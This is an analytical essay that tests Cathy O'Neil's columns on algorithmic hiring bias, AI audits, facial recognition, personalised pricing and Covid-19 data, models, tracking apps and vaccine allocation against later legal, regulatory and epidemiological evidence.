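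The state comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The city had received only two complaints in two years, and it correctly routed just 3 of the auditors' 12 test calls. Applicants often don't know that software has screened them, according to the comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), so they are unlikely to complain. The city has promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

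Some states don't require audits but have made it harder for employers to defend themselves by saying they didn't know their AI discriminated. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. Under California rules in force since October 2025, an employer's bias testing, or its failure to test, is relevant evidence in a discrimination case. Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence since 1 October 2026, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

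The federal government has gone the other way. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the job-discrimination laws, now prioritizes intentional discrimination and is shifting away from disparate impact, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission*. In July 2026 it voted to propose ending the demographic reports that larger employers file, along with related record-keeping duties, according to Paretti, Gokturk and Goldstein's *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* (2026). It also plans to rescind parts of the 1978 guidelines behind the four-fifths rule. National Law Review reports that the agency scheduled the final step for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027.

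The Justice Department has challenged disparate-impact liability itself, though DLA Piper's *EEOC withdraws affirmative action guidance under Title VII* advises employers to keep monitoring their results. That is prudent, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the main job-discrimination statute in 1991 and private plaintiffs can still sue. But if the government pursues only intentional discrimination, a company that has never calculated its ratios has less to fear from regulators, which gives the lawyer on O'Neil's second call a stronger case for not calculating them.

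### The Workday lawsuit

O'Neil predicted in 2018 that companies would ignore the problem until they faced major lawsuits, probably class actions. The largest so far is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday, which sells recruiting software to employers, discriminated against applicants aged 40 or over. In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported. Workday had warned that the group could include hundreds of millions of people, but the court said the wide reach of the alleged discrimination was no reason not to notify applicants of the case.

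More than 15,000 people have joined the lawsuit against Workday. On 10 November 2026 the company asked the judge to break up the group and to refuse wider classes covering race, sex and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says employers make the hiring decisions and there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. Workday also compares 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features with nearly 500 that hadn't, and says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both.

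That comparison proves very little, because people who got the job had no reason to join the suit. A useful comparison would include everyone who applied. Workday's point about evidence is stronger, and it illustrates O'Neil's complaint. The plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data Workday handed over doesn't include it, and nobody can calculate a ratio without it. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027 and hasn't ruled on whether Workday discriminated. O'Neil correctly predicted the lawsuits, but she also expected plaintiffs to start winning.

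### Are people any fairer?

O'Neil had debated the Deutsche Bank listener's question about double standards years earlier on the Cato Institute's website, in an exchange that opened with her essay *Why We Need Accountable Algorithms*. Caleb Watney of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, replied that human judges penalise overweight defendants and let football results affect their decisions. Julian Sanchez of Cato made an argument more relevant to hiring. He said that when thousands of managers each make slightly biased choices, every choice looks defensible and nobody can correct the overall bias, whereas an algorithm trained on those choices gives critics a single system to test and adjust. He worried that heavy regulation would push companies back to human judgement, where the same bias is harder to see.

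One of O'Neil's examples supports Sanchez's argument. O'Neil describes how St George's Hospital medical school in London automated its admissions and got sexist and xenophobic results. The program had copied the decisions of the admissions staff, and investigators could read its penalties for women and for foreign-sounding names. The column on the Data & Trust Alliance has a similar problem. O'Neil blames AI because people with distinctively Black names still get fewer interviews, then says studies show no change over time. If so, people were already discriminating this way before employers used the software.

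Her best reply is that an algorithm is easier to fix only if someone tests it, and that companies avoid testing. She doesn't think bias is inevitable. In an earlier column, *There's inherent sexism in algorithms. Time to make them gender neutral*, she praised researchers who had found sexism in a language program and corrected for it.

Research suggests that the design of a hiring algorithm matters a great deal. Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman tested screening models on a large company's past applications. A model trained in the ordinary way picked better candidates than the company's recruiters did, but far fewer Black and Hispanic ones. Another model, designed to give some chances to kinds of candidates on whom it had little data, improved both quality and diversity. An employer buying a screening model could easily mistake the first kind for the second.

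Some algorithms only turn human opinions into numbers. In *Ray Dalio Has an Unbelievable Algorithm*, from November 2017, O'Neil wrote about Bridgewater, the hedge fund where employees' ratings of one another feed a "believability" score. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that Dalio, the founder, used these scores to weigh conflicting accounts of a relationship between a senior executive, Greg Jensen, and a woman who worked under him, and that he gave more weight to Jensen's account. The woman received a settlement of more than $1 million and had to leave.

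O'Neil had seen something similar at D. E. Shaw, where her group scored trading ideas on their merits and powerful men's ideas still got higher marks. She predicted that Bridgewater's scores would reflect its hierarchy. Rob Copeland's 2023 book *The Fund* says the firm made Dalio's rating the baseline for everyone else's, so that criticism couldn't lower it. Dalio has called the book inaccurate.

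### Her commercial interest

O'Neil admits in the Data & Trust Alliance column that she sells what she recommends and stands to gain if companies spend more on checking their AI. She also gets work from lawsuits like those she predicted.

O'Neil's proposals don't look designed to bring in easy business, though. An auditor who wanted that would like New York's current law, because clients can't fail the audits. She wants audits to have pass-fail thresholds and standards that workers help write. Her firm, ORCAA, also doesn't dominate the New York market. AI Audits USA cites a study in which three other firms produced more than half of the published audits.

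A more serious worry is that even an honest audit can mislead people if the client controls the announcement. HireVue, which sells video interviews, hired ORCAA to do an audit. In January 2021 it published the audit and announced that it had stopped analysing candidates' faces. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution pointed out that the audit covered one ready-made test for early-career applicants, while HireVue's publicity made it sound like approval of much more.

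### Facial recognition and insurance

In early 2019 some Amazon shareholders asked the company to stop selling facial recognition for uses that might violate civil rights. O'Neil argued in *Amazon Can't Fix Facial Recognition* that this wouldn't work, because neither sellers nor users want to know how the software behaves. She cited an MIT study that found many times more errors for dark-skinned women than for white men. But she thought even a perfectly accurate system would identify Black people more often, because police arrest them more often and so have more of their mugshots in databases.

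O'Neil guessed that Amazon would leave the facial recognition market rather than supervise its customers, and that less prominent companies would replace it. This was a good prediction about sales to police. The shareholders' proposal failed, but in June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder, Amazon suspended police use of its software and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Clearview AI, a small start-up with a database of billions of photographs taken from the web, continued selling to police.

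O'Neil wanted the government to regulate particular uses of facial recognition. Cities acted first with blunter measures, and by December 2019 San Francisco, Oakland, Somerville and Brookline had passed bans, according to Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019). The FTC came closer to her proposal in 2023, when it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. The agency alleged that the chain's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, one of the harms O'Neil had described.

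She returned to facial analysis in June 2019 with *China Knows How to Take Away Your Health Insurance*. Ping An, China's largest insurer, was reportedly reading customers' "micro-expressions" to judge whether they were truthful and whether to insure them. (Fortune describes the same technology in Ping An's lending business, where the company claimed to read 54 micro-expressions.) O'Neil asked how anyone could train such a system. People who lie in a laboratory may not look like people who lie to an insurer, and most real lies are never discovered, so nobody can label the examples. She suspected that the software would instead learn to identify people who make claims, and she thought the greater danger was that it would do this well. Those people tend to be poorer, and in China they include minorities such as the Uyghurs.

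O'Neil feared that American insurers might soon be free to do the same. The Affordable Care Act requires them to accept sick and healthy people at the same price, and a group of states was challenging it in court with the Trump administration's support. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in 2021 because the challengers lacked standing, so the requirement survived. Her argument about incentives still applies wherever sellers are allowed to set prices based on what they can find out about each customer.

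### Surge pricing and siege pricing

O'Neil's column on pricing, *AI will rip off consumers unless they fight back* (O'Neil, 2026), begins with her great-uncle Fred, who drove around the Oregon mountains during snowstorms offering to pull out stranded drivers. He charged each driver as much as he thought that person would pay, which O'Neil calls siege pricing. Surge pricing, by contrast, responds to general conditions, as when a shop charges more for plywood before a hurricane. She accepts that surge pricing can be useful, since it discourages hoarding and encourages sellers to bring in more supplies.

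Siege pricing harms buyers by reducing their consumer surplus, the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay. Someone willing to pay up to $188 for a beanbag chair who gets it for $88 keeps $100 of surplus. A seller who knew that limit could charge $188 and take the whole $100.

Economists point out that personalised prices can help poorer buyers, and O'Neil concedes this in principle. Suppose a chair costs $50 to supply. A buyer who can pay only $60 can't buy it at a uniform price of $88 but could at a personalised price of $60. But if the seller knows exactly what that buyer will pay, the buyer pays $60 for a chair worth $60 to them and is no better off. Poorer buyers benefit only if the seller guesses too low or a competitor offers a lower price. O'Neil worries about markets where one seller dominates or every seller uses similar software, because competitors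 there won't undercut the personalised price.

Her evidence that this is already happening is weaker than her argument. She cites preliminary findings that the FTC published in January 2025, based on documents from firms that sell pricing tools. The study showed that these tools can use details such as a shopper's location and browsing history, but it described their use through hypothetical examples, so it doesn't show how often shops charge individuals different prices. O'Neil is careful to say only that intermediaries offer the tools.

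For the Instacart investigation, Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative, an economic policy group, had 437 volunteers check the prices of the same groceries at the same time. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price, and the highest was sometimes 23% above the lowest. Instacart, which ended the tests in December 2025, said the differences were random and didn't depend on personal data. By that account the tests weren't siege pricing, but sellers use random tests to learn how much more people will pay.

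O'Neil's own experiment is weaker still. She and a friend searched Amazon for "beanbag chair" at the same time, and her first result cost $188 while her friend's cost $88. The results were separate listings for two similar products, so she didn't find one product at two prices. Amazon may have steered her towards the more expensive one, but a single pair of searches can't show that her personal data made the difference.

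Since November 2025, New York has required sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. California now restricts competitors' use of shared pricing algorithms, which is relevant to O'Neil's worry about sellers with similar software. Lawmakers in California and Colorado proposed broader limits on using personal data to set prices in 2025, but Colorado's bill failed that year. A rule like New York's would not have required Amazon to notify O'Neil about the beanbag chairs if it had only changed the order of the listings. Even when a notice is required, it doesn't show what other shoppers paid, which the Instacart volunteers learned by comparing their screens.

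## The columns on Covid-19 data, models and tracking apps

In the spring of 2020, governments were closing and reopening economies based on case counts that few people trusted and models that some officials wouldn't publish. O'Neil had spent years criticising institutions that relied on bad or secret numbers, so the pandemic was an obvious subject for her column. In a March blog post, she told readers that a sceptical data scientist shouldn't trust the Covid-19 data at all. Over the following year, she made several claims that can be checked against later evidence.

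### Counting cases and deaths

In her first pandemic column, *10 Reasons to Doubt the Covid-19 Data* (13 April 2020), O'Neil called the number of infected people "close to meaningless" because it included only those who got a test, and there weren't nearly enough tests. Americans seemed to get tested only if they were ill enough for hospital. About 10% of cases were that ill, so she guessed that the true number was about ten times the official one. Antibody surveys that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran at ten American sites that spring supported her guess, putting infections at 6 to 24 times the reported cases.

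She also distrusted the death figures, though deaths ought to be easier to count. Officials often missed people who died at home, in nursing homes or in prison, and France's total rose by 40% when it began to include nursing homes. Doctors who were short of tests might not name Covid-19 as a cause. Paperwork also delayed the figures, so reported deaths tended to peak on Tuesdays and low weekend counts meant very little.

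O'Neil suggested getting around these problems by counting excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier years. She noted that lockdowns prevent some other deaths, such as those in traffic accidents, which makes the excess smaller than the number of people Covid-19 killed.

The later estimates mostly support her. Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, put worldwide excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 at 14.8 million, about 2.7 times the 5.4 million Covid-19 deaths that countries had reported. Another global study, *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, attributes the gap, much as she had, to missing tests, overlooked deaths in care homes, inconsistent definitions and politics. In the US, Rossen, Branum and colleagues (2021), in *Update on Excess Deaths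 Associated with the COVID-19 Pandemic*, cite nearly 300,000 excess deaths up to 3 October 2020, of which the CDC linked two thirds directly to Covid-19. The other third combines unrecognised Covid-19 deaths with deaths caused by the disruption, for instance among people who avoided hospitals.

But the undercount didn't last everywhere. New Jersey reported far too few deaths in March and April 2020, when O'Neil was writing. Over 2020 to 2022, however, it reported 35,555 Covid-19 deaths, more than the estimated 30,365 excess deaths, according to *Excess death estimates compared with state-reported and observed COVID-19 deaths*. Her column was a sound guide to that spring's data, but it would have misled a reader who still applied it to New Jersey two years later.

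### Why she thought a tracking app would fail

Two days later O'Neil wrote about the system that Apple and Google were building for their phones. The phones exchange anonymous codes over Bluetooth. If a user tests positive and agrees to share the result, the app warns people whose phones were nearby for long enough, so that they can quarantine.

In *The Covid-19 Tracking App Won't Work*, O'Neil asked what the app would do for the people in most danger, setting aside privacy, the subject of most of the public argument. Many of these people had no smartphone, because they were homeless or in nursing homes or prisons. Others had no health insurance and couldn't afford a test. A warning was no use to Instacart delivery workers, who already knew the job was risky but needed the money, and they could lose their livelihood by reporting an infection. O'Neil noted that only one in six people in Singapore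 had downloaded the country's app. Its prime minister credited human contact tracers, and the country also paid for tests, treatment and sick leave.

She didn't explain why low uptake matters so much. The app can record a contact only if both people have it. If 20% of people use it and everyone mixes at random, it can record 4% of contacts (20% of 20%). At Singapore's level of uptake, the figure is under 3%. People don't mix at random, though, and if app users had half their contacts with one another, the 4% would become 10%. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, concluded that Bluetooth apps were useless except in close communities where many people had them.

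### What happened in England and Wales

The best test of her prediction is the NHS COVID-19 app, which used the Apple and Google system and launched in England and Wales on 24 September 2020. Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues studied it up to the end of 2020 in *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (2021). About 28% of the population used the app regularly, so if people mixed at random, it would have covered roughly 8% of contacts.

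They estimated its effect in two ways. One was a model that started from the 1.7 million warnings the app sent. About 6% of the people who received one later tested positive, or about 100,000 people. The model then allowed for late warnings and imperfect quarantine, and added the later infections that each of those people would have set off. The result was an estimated 284,000 cases and 4,200 deaths averted.

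The other method compared neighbouring local authorities that had similar case numbers before the app's launch but different uptake afterwards. It gave an estimate of 594,000 cases and 8,700 deaths averted. Over the same months, 1.9 million people tested positive. Kendall (2021), one of the study's co-authors, admits in *Impact of NHS COVID 19 app* that it was hard to tell how much of the difference between places was due to the app.

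An app covering so few contacts could have prevented 13% of cases, as the lower estimate implies, because small reductions compound. If an app stops only 2% of infections in each round of transmission, the tenth round is about 18% smaller than it would have been.

In *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023) extended the model to the app's first year and estimated that the app averted about 1 million cases and 9,600 deaths, with a range for deaths of 4,600 to 13,000. For most of the period, they assumed that people cut their risky contacts by 60% after a warning, but the evidence for this was thin. One survey had found that only 11% of people in quarantine followed the rules properly, while another put adherence above 80%. O'Neil doubted that people could afford to stay at home, and the model can't resolve that doubt because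 it assumes that most of them did.

The comparison of neighbouring areas doesn't need that assumption, but caution may affect its results, since cautious people may both install apps and avoid crowds. The most persuasive evidence came from a software update on 29 October 2020 that lowered the threshold for a warning. The app began sending 2.9 times as many warnings per case, and its estimated effect rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. Residents' caution is unlikely to have jumped by that much in the same week. Both studies had a co-author from Zühlke, an engineering firm that helped to build the app, but even their lowest estimate is over 100,000 cases prevented in three months.

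So the app worked, and O'Neil was wrong if her headline meant that no such app could work. She was also wrong to suggest that human tracers made it unnecessary. The app reached 4.4 contacts per consenting case, compared with 1.8 for manual tracing, and many of the app's contacts were strangers whom the infected person couldn't have named.

The evidence supports her reasons better than her headline. Uptake was higher in richer areas with less poverty, as she would have expected, though people without the app also benefited when it stopped a chain of infection from reaching them. Wymant and colleagues themselves wrote that quarantine can work only with financial support. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026), published on 19 November, criticised the government on the same grounds. According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, the report found that people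 told to isolate had too little financial and practical help, and that people without digital access had trouble with the apps.

O'Neil was writing about the US, which had no free national health service and never had a national app. Digital Trends reported that some states declined to use the Apple and Google system. People are less likely to get a warning if a neighboring state has no app. Washington State officials estimated that the state's app prevented about 5,500 cases in its first four months. In Canada, *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app* (Sun, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) found lower adoption than in comparable places and estimated that the app averted at most 3% of recorded infections between March and July 2021.

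In *COVID-19 Apps Are Terrible*, Bambauer and Ray (2020) explained the American failure differently from O'Neil, blaming Apple and Google for putting privacy ahead of public health. But the NHS app had the same privacy-first design and got much better results, so the design can't be the whole explanation. The obvious differences are uptake, testing and support for people who isolate, all of which O'Neil had named.

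### Following R(t) instead of forecasts

O'Neil's May 2020 column *How Covid Models Work to Predict and Persuade* describes four kinds of model. The simplest useful kind, SIR, divides the population into susceptible, infectious and recovered people. Agent-based models simulate millions of individuals. Network models identify people with unusually many contacts, which helps in deciding whom to vaccinate first. Curve-fitting, which O'Neil dismissed, only extends the past trend. Kevin Hassett, a White House adviser, had reportedly used it to predict that deaths would fall to zero in ten days.

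The first three kinds all use the reproduction number, R(t), the average number of people each infected person infects at a given time. They forecast poorly because a small error in R(t) grows with every round of infection. Starting from 100 cases, an R(t) of 1.1 gives about 260 new cases in the tenth round, while 1.3 gives nearly 1,400. O'Neil thought this helped explain why New York prepared for a far greater need for ventilators than it turned out to have.

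In *Here's a Covid-19 Number Worth Watching* she advised readers to follow R(t). The epidemic grows when it is above one and shrinks when it is below one. She also used it to work out the threshold for herd immunity. If each case would infect three people when nobody is immune, the epidemic stops growing once two thirds of people are immune, because only one of the three can then catch the disease. Two thirds of Americans is 220 million people, and at a death rate of 1% that means 2.2 million deaths, which she noted was also the forecast of Imperial College London's model. The match is partly luck, because an uncontrolled epidemic doesn't stop at the threshold, and Imperial had assumed a less contagious virus that would infect about 80% of people.

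Her best argument for R(t) is that it can be accurate even when the data are bad. Suppose testing always finds one infection in ten. If infections rise from 1,000 to 1,200 from one round to the next, the official count rises from 100 to 120, and the ratio is 1.2 either way. In a postscript on her blog, *Forget the models, follow the R(t)*, she added that one can estimate R(t) separately from cases, hospital admissions and deaths, and compare the results.

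This works only while the bias stays the same, as she said. If testing improves and finds 15% of infections in the second round, the count goes from 100 to 180, and an epidemic growing by 20% appears to be growing by 80%. Detection changed constantly in 2020. One of her ten reasons for doubt in April was that the standard for hospital admission kept shifting, and such shifts make R(t) unreliable. Even Florida's death counts, which matched excess deaths well for most of the pandemic, missed as many as 800 deaths a week during the summer waves of 2020 and 2021, according to *Changing COVID-19 cases and deaths detection in Florida*. She also accused Texas, Florida and Georgia of manipulating their data to reopen sooner, a problem no formula can correct.

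O'Neil hoped that R(t) would show which restrictions were worth keeping. She proposed computing how much an open-air baseball stadium adds to it and then deciding whether "we can afford it". Isolating one activity's effect is much harder than tracking R(t) itself. Wymant and colleagues didn't try to estimate the NHS app's effect on R(t), because the app's use overlapped with a lockdown, local restrictions, Christmas and a new variant.

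### Arizona's secret model

On 4 May 2020 Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, announced that some businesses could reopen that week. A team from the state's universities had advised waiting until the end of the month. The Associated Press (2020) reported that within hours the health department told the team to pause its work and said it would take back the department's data, but reversed that decision within days. The governor's office told Phoenix New Times that the most reliable model came from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which hadn't published it.

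O'Neil responded with *A Secret Algorithm Is Deciding Who Will Die in America*, which called the FEMA model a weapon of math destruction. As with teacher scores, she thought officials were using a model to avoid a difficult conversation, this time about how many deaths to accept to keep businesses open. On her blog she went further and wrote that someone had used the model to "strong-arm" the governor, while in the column she wrote only that he consulted it. The Copper Courier reported nearly the opposite accusation, that the state had chosen a model to suit plans it already had. If so, the model was an excuse, and the column's title overstates its influence.

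FEMA let Arizona publish the model later that month. It predicted that the state would have enough hospital beds and ventilators even with restrictions lifted, according to the Arizona Department of Health Services' *Updated Arizona-Specific COVID-19 Models and Projections*. ABC15's *Arizona leaders release FEMA model that predicts COVID-19 cases, deaths* found that the FEMA model largely agreed with the university model up to mid-June, when the FEMA forecast ended. One version of the university forecast extended further and predicted about 3,000 deaths by 1 July.

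The stay-at-home order ended on 15 May. Average daily cases rose from 808 on 1 June to 2,026 on 15 June and passed 4,000 at the end of the month, when the state closed bars and gyms again. *Trends in COVID-19 Incidence After Implementation of Mitigation Measures* (Gallaway, Rigler and colleagues, 2020) cautions that this timing doesn't prove cause.

Earlier publication would have shown people that the forecast stopped just as the surge was starting. It probably wouldn't have changed Ducey's mind. He already had the university team's advice, and when a public model from the University of Washington predicted a shortage of intensive-care beds, the health department said Arizona could cope. Officials also had some reason to distrust forecasts, since the university team's estimate of peak demand had dropped from 15,000 hospitalisations to 600 beds in two weeks. On 6 May the department said it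 was relying mainly on real-time data instead of predictions. This approach, which was close to what O'Neil recommended later in the month, didn't prevent the surge, because current data can't show what reopening will do.

### Who gets the vaccine first

In a December 2020 column reprinted by Asharq Al-Awsat, O'Neil advised the authorities to be as open as possible about their rules for vaccine priority. Stanford's medical centre had just used a formula that passed over front-line staff, who protested with slogans such as "The algorithm sucks!" The federal government was allocating doses with Tiberius, a program from the data company Palantir, and O'Neil called the program's workings opaque. She considered even the CDC's age bands an algorithm, because they rank people by risk.

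Publishing Stanford's vaccine formula in advance would very likely have changed the hospital's decision. The formula gave points for age and place of work, which put trainee doctors at a disadvantage because they were young and moved between departments. Only seven of the more than 1,300 trainees made the first group of 5,000. Any of them could have spotted the mistake, and the hospital had no reason to defend it. It apologised and changed the plan as soon as they protested.

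The CDC's advisers worked in public, which led to a noisy argument. They had leaned towards vaccinating essential workers before older people, and critics objected that this would lead to more deaths. On 20 December the advisers gave people aged 75 and over the same priority as the most exposed workers, which mostly quieted the dispute, according to Noahpinion's *Vaccine allocation, age, and race*.

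By February 2021 O'Neil was less confident that good rules would be enough. In *Vaccinations are going well, as long as you’re white* she described spending hours on bad websites to book a dose for her 79-year-old mother. She ended up with two appointments, one of which she couldn't cancel online. A nursing-home worker with children at home would have had little time for this. Black people made up 24% of New York City's population but had received 11% of the doses for which the city recorded race. Two of her friends had received offers to skip the line for $250. Stricter checks would deter cheats but also shut out people with little time or paperwork. She thought that only something on the scale of reparations would fix the underlying inequality.
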